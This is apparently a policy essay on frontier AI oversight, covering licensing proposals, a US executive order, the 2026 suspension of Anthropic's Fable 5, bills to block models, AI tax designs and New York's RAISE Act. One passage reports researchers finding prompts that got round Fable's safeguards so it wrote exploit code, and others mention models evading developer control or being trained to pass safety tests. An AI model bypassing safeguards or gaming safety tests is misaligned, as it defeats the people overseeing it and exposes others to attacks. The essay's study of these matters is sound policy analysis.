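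An application licence would cover products built on a licensed model. The developer would declare the product's purpose and sector, so that it could not win approval for one narrow use and then sell the model for others. Approval would be automatic for a product that closely resembled a licensed one and added no significant capabilities.

A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a dangerous model to be shut down. The commission could also ban some capabilities at any scale, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. Developers could not get a licence for banned capabilities, whatever evidence they provided.

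### Executive Order 14409

The American process grew out of worries about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump responded on June 2 by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The order tells officials to create a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the two sides can choose together. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),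 an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

Because the trigger is what a model can do, a developer cannot escape it by training more efficiently, as it could with a compute threshold. But the threshold is classified, so the developer cannot look it up. And since only cyber capabilities count, a model that is good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the definition.

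All of this is voluntary. The order sets no standard that a model must pass, and one clause states that this part of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, raises the opposite possibility, that companies could come to feel obliged to accept the review periods and partner lists.

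### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

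The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got round Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, the suspension removed very little capability from the world. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the Commerce Department's letter gave no evidence that outsiders could compare with it.

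The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce sent one company a confidential notice that it now needed a licence to export a particular item. The power to do this comes from the export-control rules, which also govern chip sales to China. Sending a model's weights abroad would probably count as exporting technology. But Fable's users receive only answers, not the weights, and the department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order.

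On June 26 the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a letter that exempted the organisations on an attached list, along with their foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

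Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models, according to a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick also posted that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

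### Licensing in law or only in practice

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during those weeks. On June 26, at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

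For Fable and Mythos, the claim is close to literally true. Between June 12 and June 30, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners access to the models. An authority withheld permission, then granted it for a list of customers, and finally lifted the requirement after receiving commitments. The system lacked only protections for applicants, such as a published standard and a set procedure.

The claim is weaker for GPT-5.6. OpenAI could lawfully have launched the model but chose not to. It may have feared a letter like Anthropic's, but it may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a government that buys its services. One suspension is too little evidence to tell how often officials would punish a refusal.

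The order's clause on licensing only prevents officials from reading one section of the order as a licensing power. Another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, and Commerce relied on export-control law for the suspension. The Center for American Progress also sees the suspension as starkly contradicting the licensing clause, but that clause protects developers much less than it appears to.

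In September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a further set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the president's new term for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted at a meeting on December 3. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have the board committee review compliance by the same January date.

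A licensing authority might well impose the same duties as licence conditions, but the accord grants no licence that a company could lose for missing a deadline. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the text contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later make the steps compulsory.

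### Two bills that would let officials block a model

Anthropic objected to how the government suspended Fable but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The company has circulated a draft bill to create such a process. Politico obtained the text, which Business Today summarises in *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The House FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the commerce secretary act first, according to its sponsors' summary.

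| | Export-control letter of June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | National security, with no details in the letter | Foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who can stop the model | Commerce Department | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Commerce secretary |
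| When the government must justify itself | Only if someone sues | Before the model stops | After the order, if the developer contests it |

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. No other federal agency or official could halt a model, and the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

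The bills differ mainly in who bears the risk during a dispute. Under Anthropic's draft, a dangerous model could stay in use for ten days if a judge took that long to decide. The FRONTIER Act could keep a safe model out of use until the developer got the order overturned. Ten days without a model would reduce sales and disrupt customers, but ten days of attacks on a power grid could do irreversible damage. The secretary should therefore probably be able to suspend a model immediately for a very short time, with a judge's approval needed to extend the suspension.

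Neither route fits the June suspension well. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, a judge would have had little reason to find an imminent danger to 50 people, and the secretary would have struggled to write such a finding. If the government had stronger evidence, either bill would have made it produce some of that evidence. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that $1 billion and 50 people are high thresholds and that a company subject to the rules wrote them, but the numbers match those in California's SB 53. The word "imminent" may restrict the government more than the thresholds do, since a stolen model might take months to cause a disaster.

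Both bills leave the burden on the government. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would shift it to developers. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, or face a fine of $1 million a day. A company with revenue of $5 billion a year takes in about $13.7 million a day, so it could treat the fine as a charge of about 7 percent of revenue for operating without permission. If developers can afford a fixed penalty, a licence can become something like a levy.

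### Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals

Any test for dangerous models will stop some safe ones and pass some dangerous ones. Suppose 100 new models come up for approval and two are dangerous. A test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones would stop, on average, 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so more than four in five of the models it stopped would be safe.

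A stricter test might catch 99 percent of dangerous models but fail 30 percent of safe ones. It would prevent another 0.18 dangerous releases and refuse another 19.6 safe models, or about 109 more wrongful refusals for each additional dangerous release prevented. If a wrongful refusal costs the public and the developer $100 million, the stricter test is worth having only if a dangerous release does more than $10.9 billion of damage. A serious pandemic would do many times that much damage, but an incident that barely met SB 53's definition of a catastrophe would do far less.

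Attaching conditions to an approval makes these errors less harmful. An authority that can approve a model for some customers, or with one feature blocked, can preserve some of the benefits of a model it has doubts about. Fable returned on terms of this kind, though its new filter also rejected some harmless requests. Only a better test reduces both kinds of error at once, however, and Anderljung and colleagues described the tests of 2023 as at an early stage.

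### Incumbents, discretion and delay

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that broadcast licences first came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually persuaded the government to weaken or drop those duties. Licence holders kept their protection from competitors, grew rich and used the resulting political power to defend their position. Wheeler expects the same from AI licences, which OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress to create. AI licences would also miss the many models that anyone can freely download and modify, just as broadcast licences failed to stop pirate radio.

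The comparison is imperfect because the FCC has to turn applicants away, since two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interference. A safety authority could license every developer that passed. The barrier to newcomers would be the cost of applying. A $20 million application would take 2 percent of a $1 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, which would need public money. The political part of Wheeler's warning is harder to answer, because a handful of licensed developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for conditions that suited them.

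Wheeler would prefer standards for the effects of all AI products, enforced by a new agency. One of his examples is a talking Elmo doll, which had to meet FCC criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal. But requiring a product to meet an agency's criteria and carry its seal is close to licensing it, so Wheeler's alternative may differ from a licence mainly in covering more products and not protecting anyone from competition.

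The main complaint about the American process became how much discretion it gave officials. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and kept it confidential. In a September 9 coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holds back a model to help a competitor in which the president has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when Commerce suspended Fable, and without published reasons nobody could rule out a connection.

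Some discretion is unavoidable, because legislators cannot list every dangerous ability in advance. The NSA also has good reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who decides, how long they have and how a developer can appeal.

Delay matters more for AI than for most licensed products because new models appear so often. Under the draft order's 90-day limit, a developer that released four covered models a year could have had one under review almost all the time. Under the 30-day limit, reviews could take up about a third of the year. Part of that time adds little delay, since the government can test a model while the developer finishes its own checks. Automatic approval of minor updates, as in ControlAI's plan, would reduce delays further. Outdated standards may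 be a greater danger. Anderljung and colleagues warned that rules adopted too early could become fixed to the technology of the day. A slow review against an outdated test would delay safe models without stopping dangerous ones.

### What vetting leaves unfunded

The executive order depends on money that Congress has already provided for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service notes that this leaves unclear how agencies will pay for the new work. The Treasury, for example, is supposed to run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities but did not specifically request funds for it in the 2027 budget. A shortage of expert staff is also a safety problem because, as Anderljung and colleagues point out, companies can more easily influence regulators who know much less than the companies do.

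Developers have filled part of the gap themselves. When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic promised technical staff to work alongside the government's testers and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. These contributions in kind came from a company that had just got its models back, but no one has shown that the department demanded them in return for its approval. Still, an agency that relies on a developer's computers and engineers to test that developer's models will find it harder to fail one, and the developer can withdraw the help at any time.

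ControlAI would fund its proposed commission with fees from the companies the commission regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that the industry would pay for. Such funding could improve the tests and so reduce both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. It would also give the regulator a financial interest in the companies it polices. The Commerce Department had no such interest in June, because neither suspending nor restoring Fable affected its revenue.

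Even a well-funded licensing authority would raise no money for people who lose work to AI. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to address job losses alongside frontier safety, and expects that controls on frontier models alone will not settle public anger about AI.

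## A levy without a licence: taxes on tokens and AI revenue

Congress could raise money for people who lose work to AI without giving any official the power to approve or block a model. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on data centres, chips, training data, AI products and layoffs. Proposals aimed at AI companies themselves also vary widely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Mark Kelly, both Democrats, have introduced bills. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a flat charge on revenue. In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, has proposed an international tax on tokens. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, wants a European levy to support culture.

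| Proposal | What it would tax | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tokens or AI revenue, whichever gives the larger bill | Jobs in areas such as housing and child care |
| Amodei's suggestion | Revenue from model use | Redistribution in some form |
| Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act | Digital advertising revenue, AI usage and excess profits | Worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits |
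| IPPR's token tax | Tokens | Public services, as AI reduces the revenue from taxes on work |
| Mensch's content levy | Revenue of companies that offer AI models in Europe | New creative work and the cultural sector |

None of the five would require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

### Revenue or profit

The leading developers have large sales but spend even more. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. A new tax on profit would not yet raise anything from them, even if their products replaced many workers. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use and called it a reasonable solution, although it was against his own economic interest.

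The table applies three taxes to a hypothetical developer with revenue of $40 billion, in a year of losses, a year of small profits and a year of large profits. The last row applies the 50 percent rate of Kelly's excess-profits tax to profit above $4 billion, an assumed threshold.

| $ billion | Loss | Small profit | Large profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Costs | 46 | 38 | 25 |
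| Profit | −6 | 2 | 15 |
| 3% of revenue | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 12% of profit | 0 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 50% of profit above $4 billion | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The revenue levy raises $1.2 billion in every case, which suits a government with a fixed programme to fund. But it takes 60 percent of a small profit and only 8 percent of a large one, and it increases the $6 billion loss to $7.2 billion. The two profit taxes vary with the developer's ability to pay, but they raise nothing in the loss-making year.

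In the good year, the government would gain $948 million overall from the $1.2 billion levy, because companies can normally deduct such a levy before they work out their income tax. At the federal rate of 21 percent, the deduction would reduce the developer's income tax by $252 million.

A revenue levy can also stop sales that would have benefited both sides. Suppose an AI service sells for $100 and costs $98 to provide. A $3 levy turns a profit of $2 into a loss of $1, so the developer has to raise the price or drop the service. A 12 percent tax on profit would take 24 cents and leave the service worth selling. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that analysts at the Tax Foundation, a research group, favour taxing profits and think it would harm American competitiveness less.

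Casar's answer, quoted in Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, is that an AI tax works even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit. That is a good reason to tax revenue for the next few years, but a weaker one once the developers are profitable. A legislature could plan for this by letting companies credit the revenue levy against a later tax on profit.

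According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, Kelly's bill would combine a 5 percent tax on digital advertising revenue with the excess-profits tax and a tax on AI usage. In its year of losses, the hypothetical developer would owe only the usage tax unless it sold advertising. A company with $200 billion of digital advertising revenue would owe $10 billion in advertising tax. Kelly's fund might therefore depend more in its early years on large advertising companies than on the companies whose models replace workers.

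### How the token tax would work

Casar introduced his bill in August 2026 with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. He had argued in The American Prospect that a token tax is practical because AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers.

PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a legislation-tracking service, explains that under the bill a company owes the larger of two amounts. The first is 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes. The second is 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, plus some dealings with related companies. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said the bill uses two calculations because a company might otherwise escape the tax by changing the definition of a token.

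For the invented developer, the revenue calculation gives $1.2 billion. The token calculation gives more only if its tokens are worth over $60 billion, one and a half times its revenue. That could happen if it runs a large free chatbot or uses its models heavily in its own work. With tokens worth $70 billion, it would owe $1.4 billion. The tax owed therefore depends heavily on whether unsold tokens count. PRIA refers to tokens "processed", but Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens that companies sell. If only sold tokens counted, their value would be close to revenue and the 2 percent token calculation would rarely matter.

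Taxing the value of tokens is better than taxing their number. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would add 50 percent to the price of a small model that costs 20 cents per million, but only 1 percent to the price of a large model that costs $10. This would give customers a reason to use large models for simple work. The charge would also become a larger share of the price each time token prices fell. A percentage tax on value avoids both problems, but it requires estimating the value of tokens that are not sold.

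The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and they increase when unemployment is higher. The bill measures unemployment using U-4, which includes people who want work but have given up looking. The rising rates make the levy resemble insurance, since it brings in more money when more people need jobs. But U-4 also rises in recessions that AI did not cause. After a banking crisis, for example, AI companies would face a higher rate just as their customers were cutting back. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax, but only in an extraordinary national emergency.

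At the starting rates, the sums are small compared with the problem the sponsors describe. If a public job costs $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, the invented developer's $1.2 billion would fund 20,000 jobs. A million jobs would cost $60 billion a year, and a 3 percent levy would need $2 trillion of AI revenue to raise that much. If AI did replace millions of workers, both AI revenue and the rate would be much higher. Even so, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution doubt that a specific tax on AI would achieve what its supporters hope. In an August post, which Leddy summarises, they say such a tax would slow the adoption of AI without necessarily raising enough to address the national debt, and they would rather reform the taxation of capital in general.

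*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking further ahead. It models an economy in which AI can do every valuable task better than people. Software is then plentiful, and growth depends on how fast companies can build the chips and robots that run it. The owners of this equipment receive a rising share of income, eventually almost all of it. To reduce inequality permanently, a government would therefore have to tax physical capital or share its ownership. On this reasoning, a token tax could still help in the coming years, but tokens would gradually become the wrong thing to tax.

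### Who pays, and who bears the cost

A legislature has to decide which company in the supply chain owes the tax. A developer that sells access to its model is the obvious choice, but an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no seller. Casar's bill would charge the company that deploys such a model if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. This closes a loophole, but the tax is hard to assess. If a company installs an open model and hires 50 fewer people the next year, the tax inspector has to work out how many it would have hired without the model.

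AI revenue is also hard to measure at companies with many products. If a search engine puts AI answers beside its advertisements, nobody can say exactly how much of the advertising revenue comes from AI. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing a product as AI if the company markets it as AI. This is easy to administer and discourages companies from exaggerating their use of AI, though a company could respond by describing a real AI product as ordinary software.

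Most proposals exempt smaller companies, and a poorly designed threshold can make the tax bill jump suddenly. Suppose the 3 percent levy covers every company with revenue above $500 million. A company with $499 million owes nothing, while one with $501 million owes about $15 million, so a growing company might delay sales or split in two to avoid the levy. The legislature could instead tax only the revenue above $500 million. The second company would then owe $30,000, and the developer with $40 billion in revenue would save only $15 million.

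The company that pays the tax can pass the cost on to someone else. Economists call the final division of the burden the tax's incidence. Suppose a developer facing a 3% tax on revenue raises the price of a $100 service to $102. It owes $3.06 and keeps $98.94. The customer pays $2 more and the developer receives $1.06 less, so the customer bears about two-thirds of the tax. Developers can pass on more when all their rivals owe the same levy, and less when customers can switch to an untaxed model.

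This is a serious weakness in a levy meant to share AI's gains, because some of the money for displaced workers would come from hospitals, small businesses and consumers who use AI rather than from the developers' shareholders. A tax on excess profits is harder to pass on, because the price that maximises a company's profit before the tax usually also maximises it after the tax.

Ben Ansell, the Oxford professor who wrote IPPR's report, also thinks a token tax would probably need international co-operation. If Britain taxed tokens alone, according to the report as quoted in The National, British companies that used AI would pay a tax that their foreign rivals escaped, and Britain would have to ask American and Chinese developers to let it audit them continuously. If the token tax fails, Ansell's fallback is a tax on "unearned rents" from AI. In economics, rents are returns above what a company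 needs to stay in business.

Mensch avoids part of this problem by choosing a different payer. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the levy would cover every commercial provider that markets or operates a model in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. A developer could escape it only by giving up European customers, not by moving its offices or data centres. European regulators could check sales more easily than a foreign developer's token counts. But businesses in Europe might still pay more for AI than their competitors elsewhere.

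### A different base for each purpose

Faivre and Cen discuss three purposes for an AI tax and argue that legislators should choose the purpose first, because each calls for a different tax base.

A levy for redistribution should fall where the gains are, such as on profits or revenue, largely regardless of whether a particular sale did harm. A levy to pay for oversight can fall on the activity that creates work for the regulator, such as large training runs or the use of AI in high-risk settings. A levy to correct harmful conduct should have a base that is as close as possible to the harm and that the company can reduce.

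A tax base that suits one purpose can fail badly at another. A 3 percent revenue levy collects $1.2 billion from the developer with $40 billion of revenue, most of it from office software, and nothing from a new laboratory that has no sales and is training a model with dangerous biological skills. That is reasonable if the aim is to share gains, but a levy meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe should charge the laboratory more than the developer.

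A tax on purchases of data-centre time would cover both the training and use of AI models, whereas a token tax on customers misses training. But large companies could avoid a purchase tax by building their own data centres, so Faivre and Cen suggest a charge per unit of computing that would also apply to a company's own machines. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a still simpler base, a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity in data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. According to Leddy, she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. Electricity use can be metered reliably, but the readings can't be used to tell a dangerous training run from video streaming.

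### Can a levy make models safer?

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that companies do too much of a harmful activity when other people bear part of the cost. A tax equal to that part of the cost gives companies a reason to stop at the right point. For AI, this would be a tax on risk.

Suppose a developer expects to earn $300 million from a new model. Without safeguards, the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage to others, so the expected harm is $500 million. Safeguards would cost $100 million and cut the chance to 0.1 percent, reducing the expected harm to $50 million. With no tax, the developer releases the model without safeguards and keeps the $300 million. If it has to pay a tax equal to the expected harm, it would lose $200 million without safeguards and earn $150 million with them, so it chooses the safeguards.

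A corrective charge is attractive because officials don't need to know which safeguards work best or what they cost. The developer knows more about both, and the charge gives it a reason to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk. A safety standard might prescribe an expensive method, and it gives the developer no reason to do better than the standard requires.

#### Measuring the risk

However, officials do need to know the risk. In the example, suppose they put the chance of disaster without safeguards at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, and still believe that safeguards remove nine-tenths of it. The tax without safeguards falls to $5 million, so the developer pays it and skips the safeguards. If they put the chance at 5 percent, the tax is $2.5 billion without safeguards and $250 million with them. Since the safeguards cost another $100 million, the developer would lose $50 million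 even on the safer version, so it does not release the model. Experts could easily disagree by this much. Faivre and Cen consider estimates of capability, probability and harm inherently speculative for catastrophic risks.

Tokens and revenue are easier to count than risk, but a tax on either would track risk poorly. A million tokens of recipes are harmless, while a few thousand tokens of working attack code could shut down a hospital. If criminals accounted for $1 million of the developer's $40 billion in sales, the 3 percent levy on their use would be $30,000, too little to deter them or the developer. The levy would also come too late if thieves stole a model, or the model escaped its developer's control, before anyone had bought a token.

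A charge on training would apply earlier. It could rise faster than the amount of computing, so that developers paid $100 million for a run of 10^26 operations and $400 million for one twice as large. This would give them a reason to train smaller models. But as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed, better algorithms can produce a frontier model with less computing, so the charge would reward efficiency whether or not the model was safe.

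#### Careful and careless developers

A uniform levy also does little to reward caution. If two developers each have revenue of $40 billion, and one spends $2 billion a year on safety while the other spends $200 million, both owe $1.2 billion. A developer that loses $100 million of sales because its filter refuses risky requests does save $3 million in tax, but that is unlikely to change its decision about the filter.

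The best reply is to reduce the levy for companies that behave well. Suppose a developer can subtract half of its safety spending from the levy, up to half of what it owes. The careful developer reaches the limit and pays $600 million, while the careless one subtracts $100 million and pays $1.1 billion. Each extra dollar the careless developer spends on safety costs it only 50 cents, until its total safety spending reaches $1.2 billion.

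The credit gives the government a second instrument, since it can change the credit rate without changing the levy rate. But if every developer spent enough to reach the credit's limit, revenue would halve, and the government would have to raise the levy to pay for its programmes.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as safety spending. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and the developer might have paid for it anyway. A company could relabel part of its ordinary engineering as "safety" and claim the credit without reducing any risk. Faivre and Cen discuss rewarding results instead, with lower rates for models that do well on public safety tests. They warn that companies may train their models to pass the tests without making them much safer.

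These are the same imperfect tests that a licensing authority would use, but failing them has different consequences under a levy. Suppose that passing reduces the levy from 3 to 2 percent. If a safe model wrongly fails, its developer pays the public an extra $400 million. Customers can still use the model, which they would lose under a licence. A licence works better when a dangerous model fails, because the authority can keep it off the market, whereas under the levy the developer can pay the extra $400 million and release it.

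Reduced rates are therefore best for improvements that are useful but not essential, such as faster incident reports or more outside testing. They are a poor way to enforce a rule that no company should break.

#### Payment as permission

A company that has paid for a harm may also feel entitled to cause it. Faivre and Cen call this a moral licence and find it most worrying where payment cannot undo the harm. They add that putting a price on some rights violations, such as discrimination, may be wrong in principle.

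Developers who paid Mensch's levy would explicitly gain protection from legal liability for training on material accessible online. Money can at least make up for lost income, but the fund would invest in new work and the cultural sector, so a writer whose book a company had used might receive nothing. In recommendations adopted the same month, the European Parliament rejected a global licence to train in return for a flat-rate payment, according to ITPro. It wanted rights holders to be able to refuse.

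Money cannot repair mass deaths, so a levy should never give a developer a defence against safety rules or lawsuits. A legislature can write this into the law in one sentence, but it is harder to stop politicians from adopting a levy instead of safety rules. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* contrasted President Biden's safety-focused executive order of 2023 with Kelly's original 2025 plan, which gave safety much less attention. It suggested that after several defeats over AI rules, Democrats might be turning from restrictions on models to taxes on the industry, and warned that either could hold back innovation if taken too far. One plan does not establish a trend, however, and Casar has proposed both a token tax and a ban on superintelligence.

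#### Spending the money on safety

A levy could do more for safety through the work it funds than through its effect on prices. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. The invented developer's $1.2 billion is 120 times as much. A levy of 0.025 percent on this one company would match the centre's budget and would hardly affect the company's prices or decisions. The case for using a levy to fund safety work therefore does not depend on whether anyone can price catastrophic risk.

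### Reserving the money for a purpose

Casar's and Kelly's bills would both put the revenue into a trust fund, reserving it for purposes listed in the law. Supporters think this makes a new tax more acceptable. In Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten praises the bill because its tax would contribute directly to affected workers and communities. In a June survey cited by Ramzanali, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI to fund support for workers. In an October survey, 64 percent of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the five-point gap does not show that earmarking increases support. Both suggest that the taxes are popular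 with or without earmarking.

Earmarking can also protect a programme from annual budget disputes. An agency that tests AI models needs to hire specialists and build secure computing facilities, which is difficult if its budget may disappear next year. Reason Foundation mentions the Universal Service Fund as a precedent. American telecommunications companies must pay into it, and the money subsidises telephone and broadband service in rural and other underserved areas.

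But earmarked revenue rises and falls with its tax base. A fund that relied on excess profits would receive nothing from the hypothetical developer in two of its three years. Kelly's bill provides for the early years with a $30 billion appropriation, which the fund must repay over time. If it repaid $3 billion a year, the first $3 billion of its annual receipts would go to repayment instead of workers for ten years.

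The main argument against earmarking is that legislators do not know what they will need the money for. In March 2026, Kelly presented his fund as a way to pay for electrical infrastructure so that data centres did not push up household bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026). By September, the bill concentrated on career programmes, small businesses and unemployment benefits of at least 75 percent of a worker's former wage, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Both uses are reasonable, but if legislators had reserved the money for power lines in March, they would have had to amend the law six months later.

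Casar's bill similarly caps the share of the fund that could go to the main federal training programmes at 20 percent a year. Casar prefers to create jobs directly, and compared relying on training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". He may be right, but if training worked better than public jobs, officials could not raise its share above the cap without a new law. A legislature could reduce this risk by reserving the money for a broad aim, such as helping displaced workers, and reviewing how it is divided every few years.

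Earmarking also fails if lawmakers use the new money to replace an existing budget. To prevent this, Congress could release levy money to an agency only in years when it also provided the agency's usual appropriation. NIST, the federal standards institute, received at least $55 million for AI research in 2026. A requirement to keep providing $55 million would help at first, but with inflation of 3 percent a year, that sum would buy what about $41 million buys today after ten years. The requirement would have to rise with prices, and a later Congress could still repeal it.

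Finally, earmarking can tie the levy to safety decisions even when no licence depends on payment. Suppose a safety agency receives the whole 3 percent levy and considers blocking a product that earns the developer $10 billion a year. Blocking it would cost the agency $300 million a year. If the money instead funded public jobs at $60,000 each, 5,000 jobs would depend on the decision, and the child-care centres and builders employing those people would have a reason to oppose blocking the product. The legislature could avoid this by guaranteeing each programme a fixed sum and letting the general budget absorb changes in levy revenue. Blocking the product would still cost the government $300 million a year, but neither the agency nor the employers would lose funding.

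## Charging developers for their own oversight: New York's RAISE Act

On January 1, 2027, New York will begin charging the largest frontier developers for their own supervision. The charges are much smaller than the proposed token taxes, but the law ties them to a company's right to operate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, the amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to register and share the cost of the office that oversees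 them.

### Registration with a bill attached

Section 1428 of the Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owners or the details in the statement change.

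The Act creates a register rather than a licence, and every developer on it must pay. The filing requirement resembles a licence because operating without filing is unlawful. But the statement contains no test results, and the section gives officials no power to reject a developer whose models are dangerous, to attach safety conditions or to withdraw the registration later.

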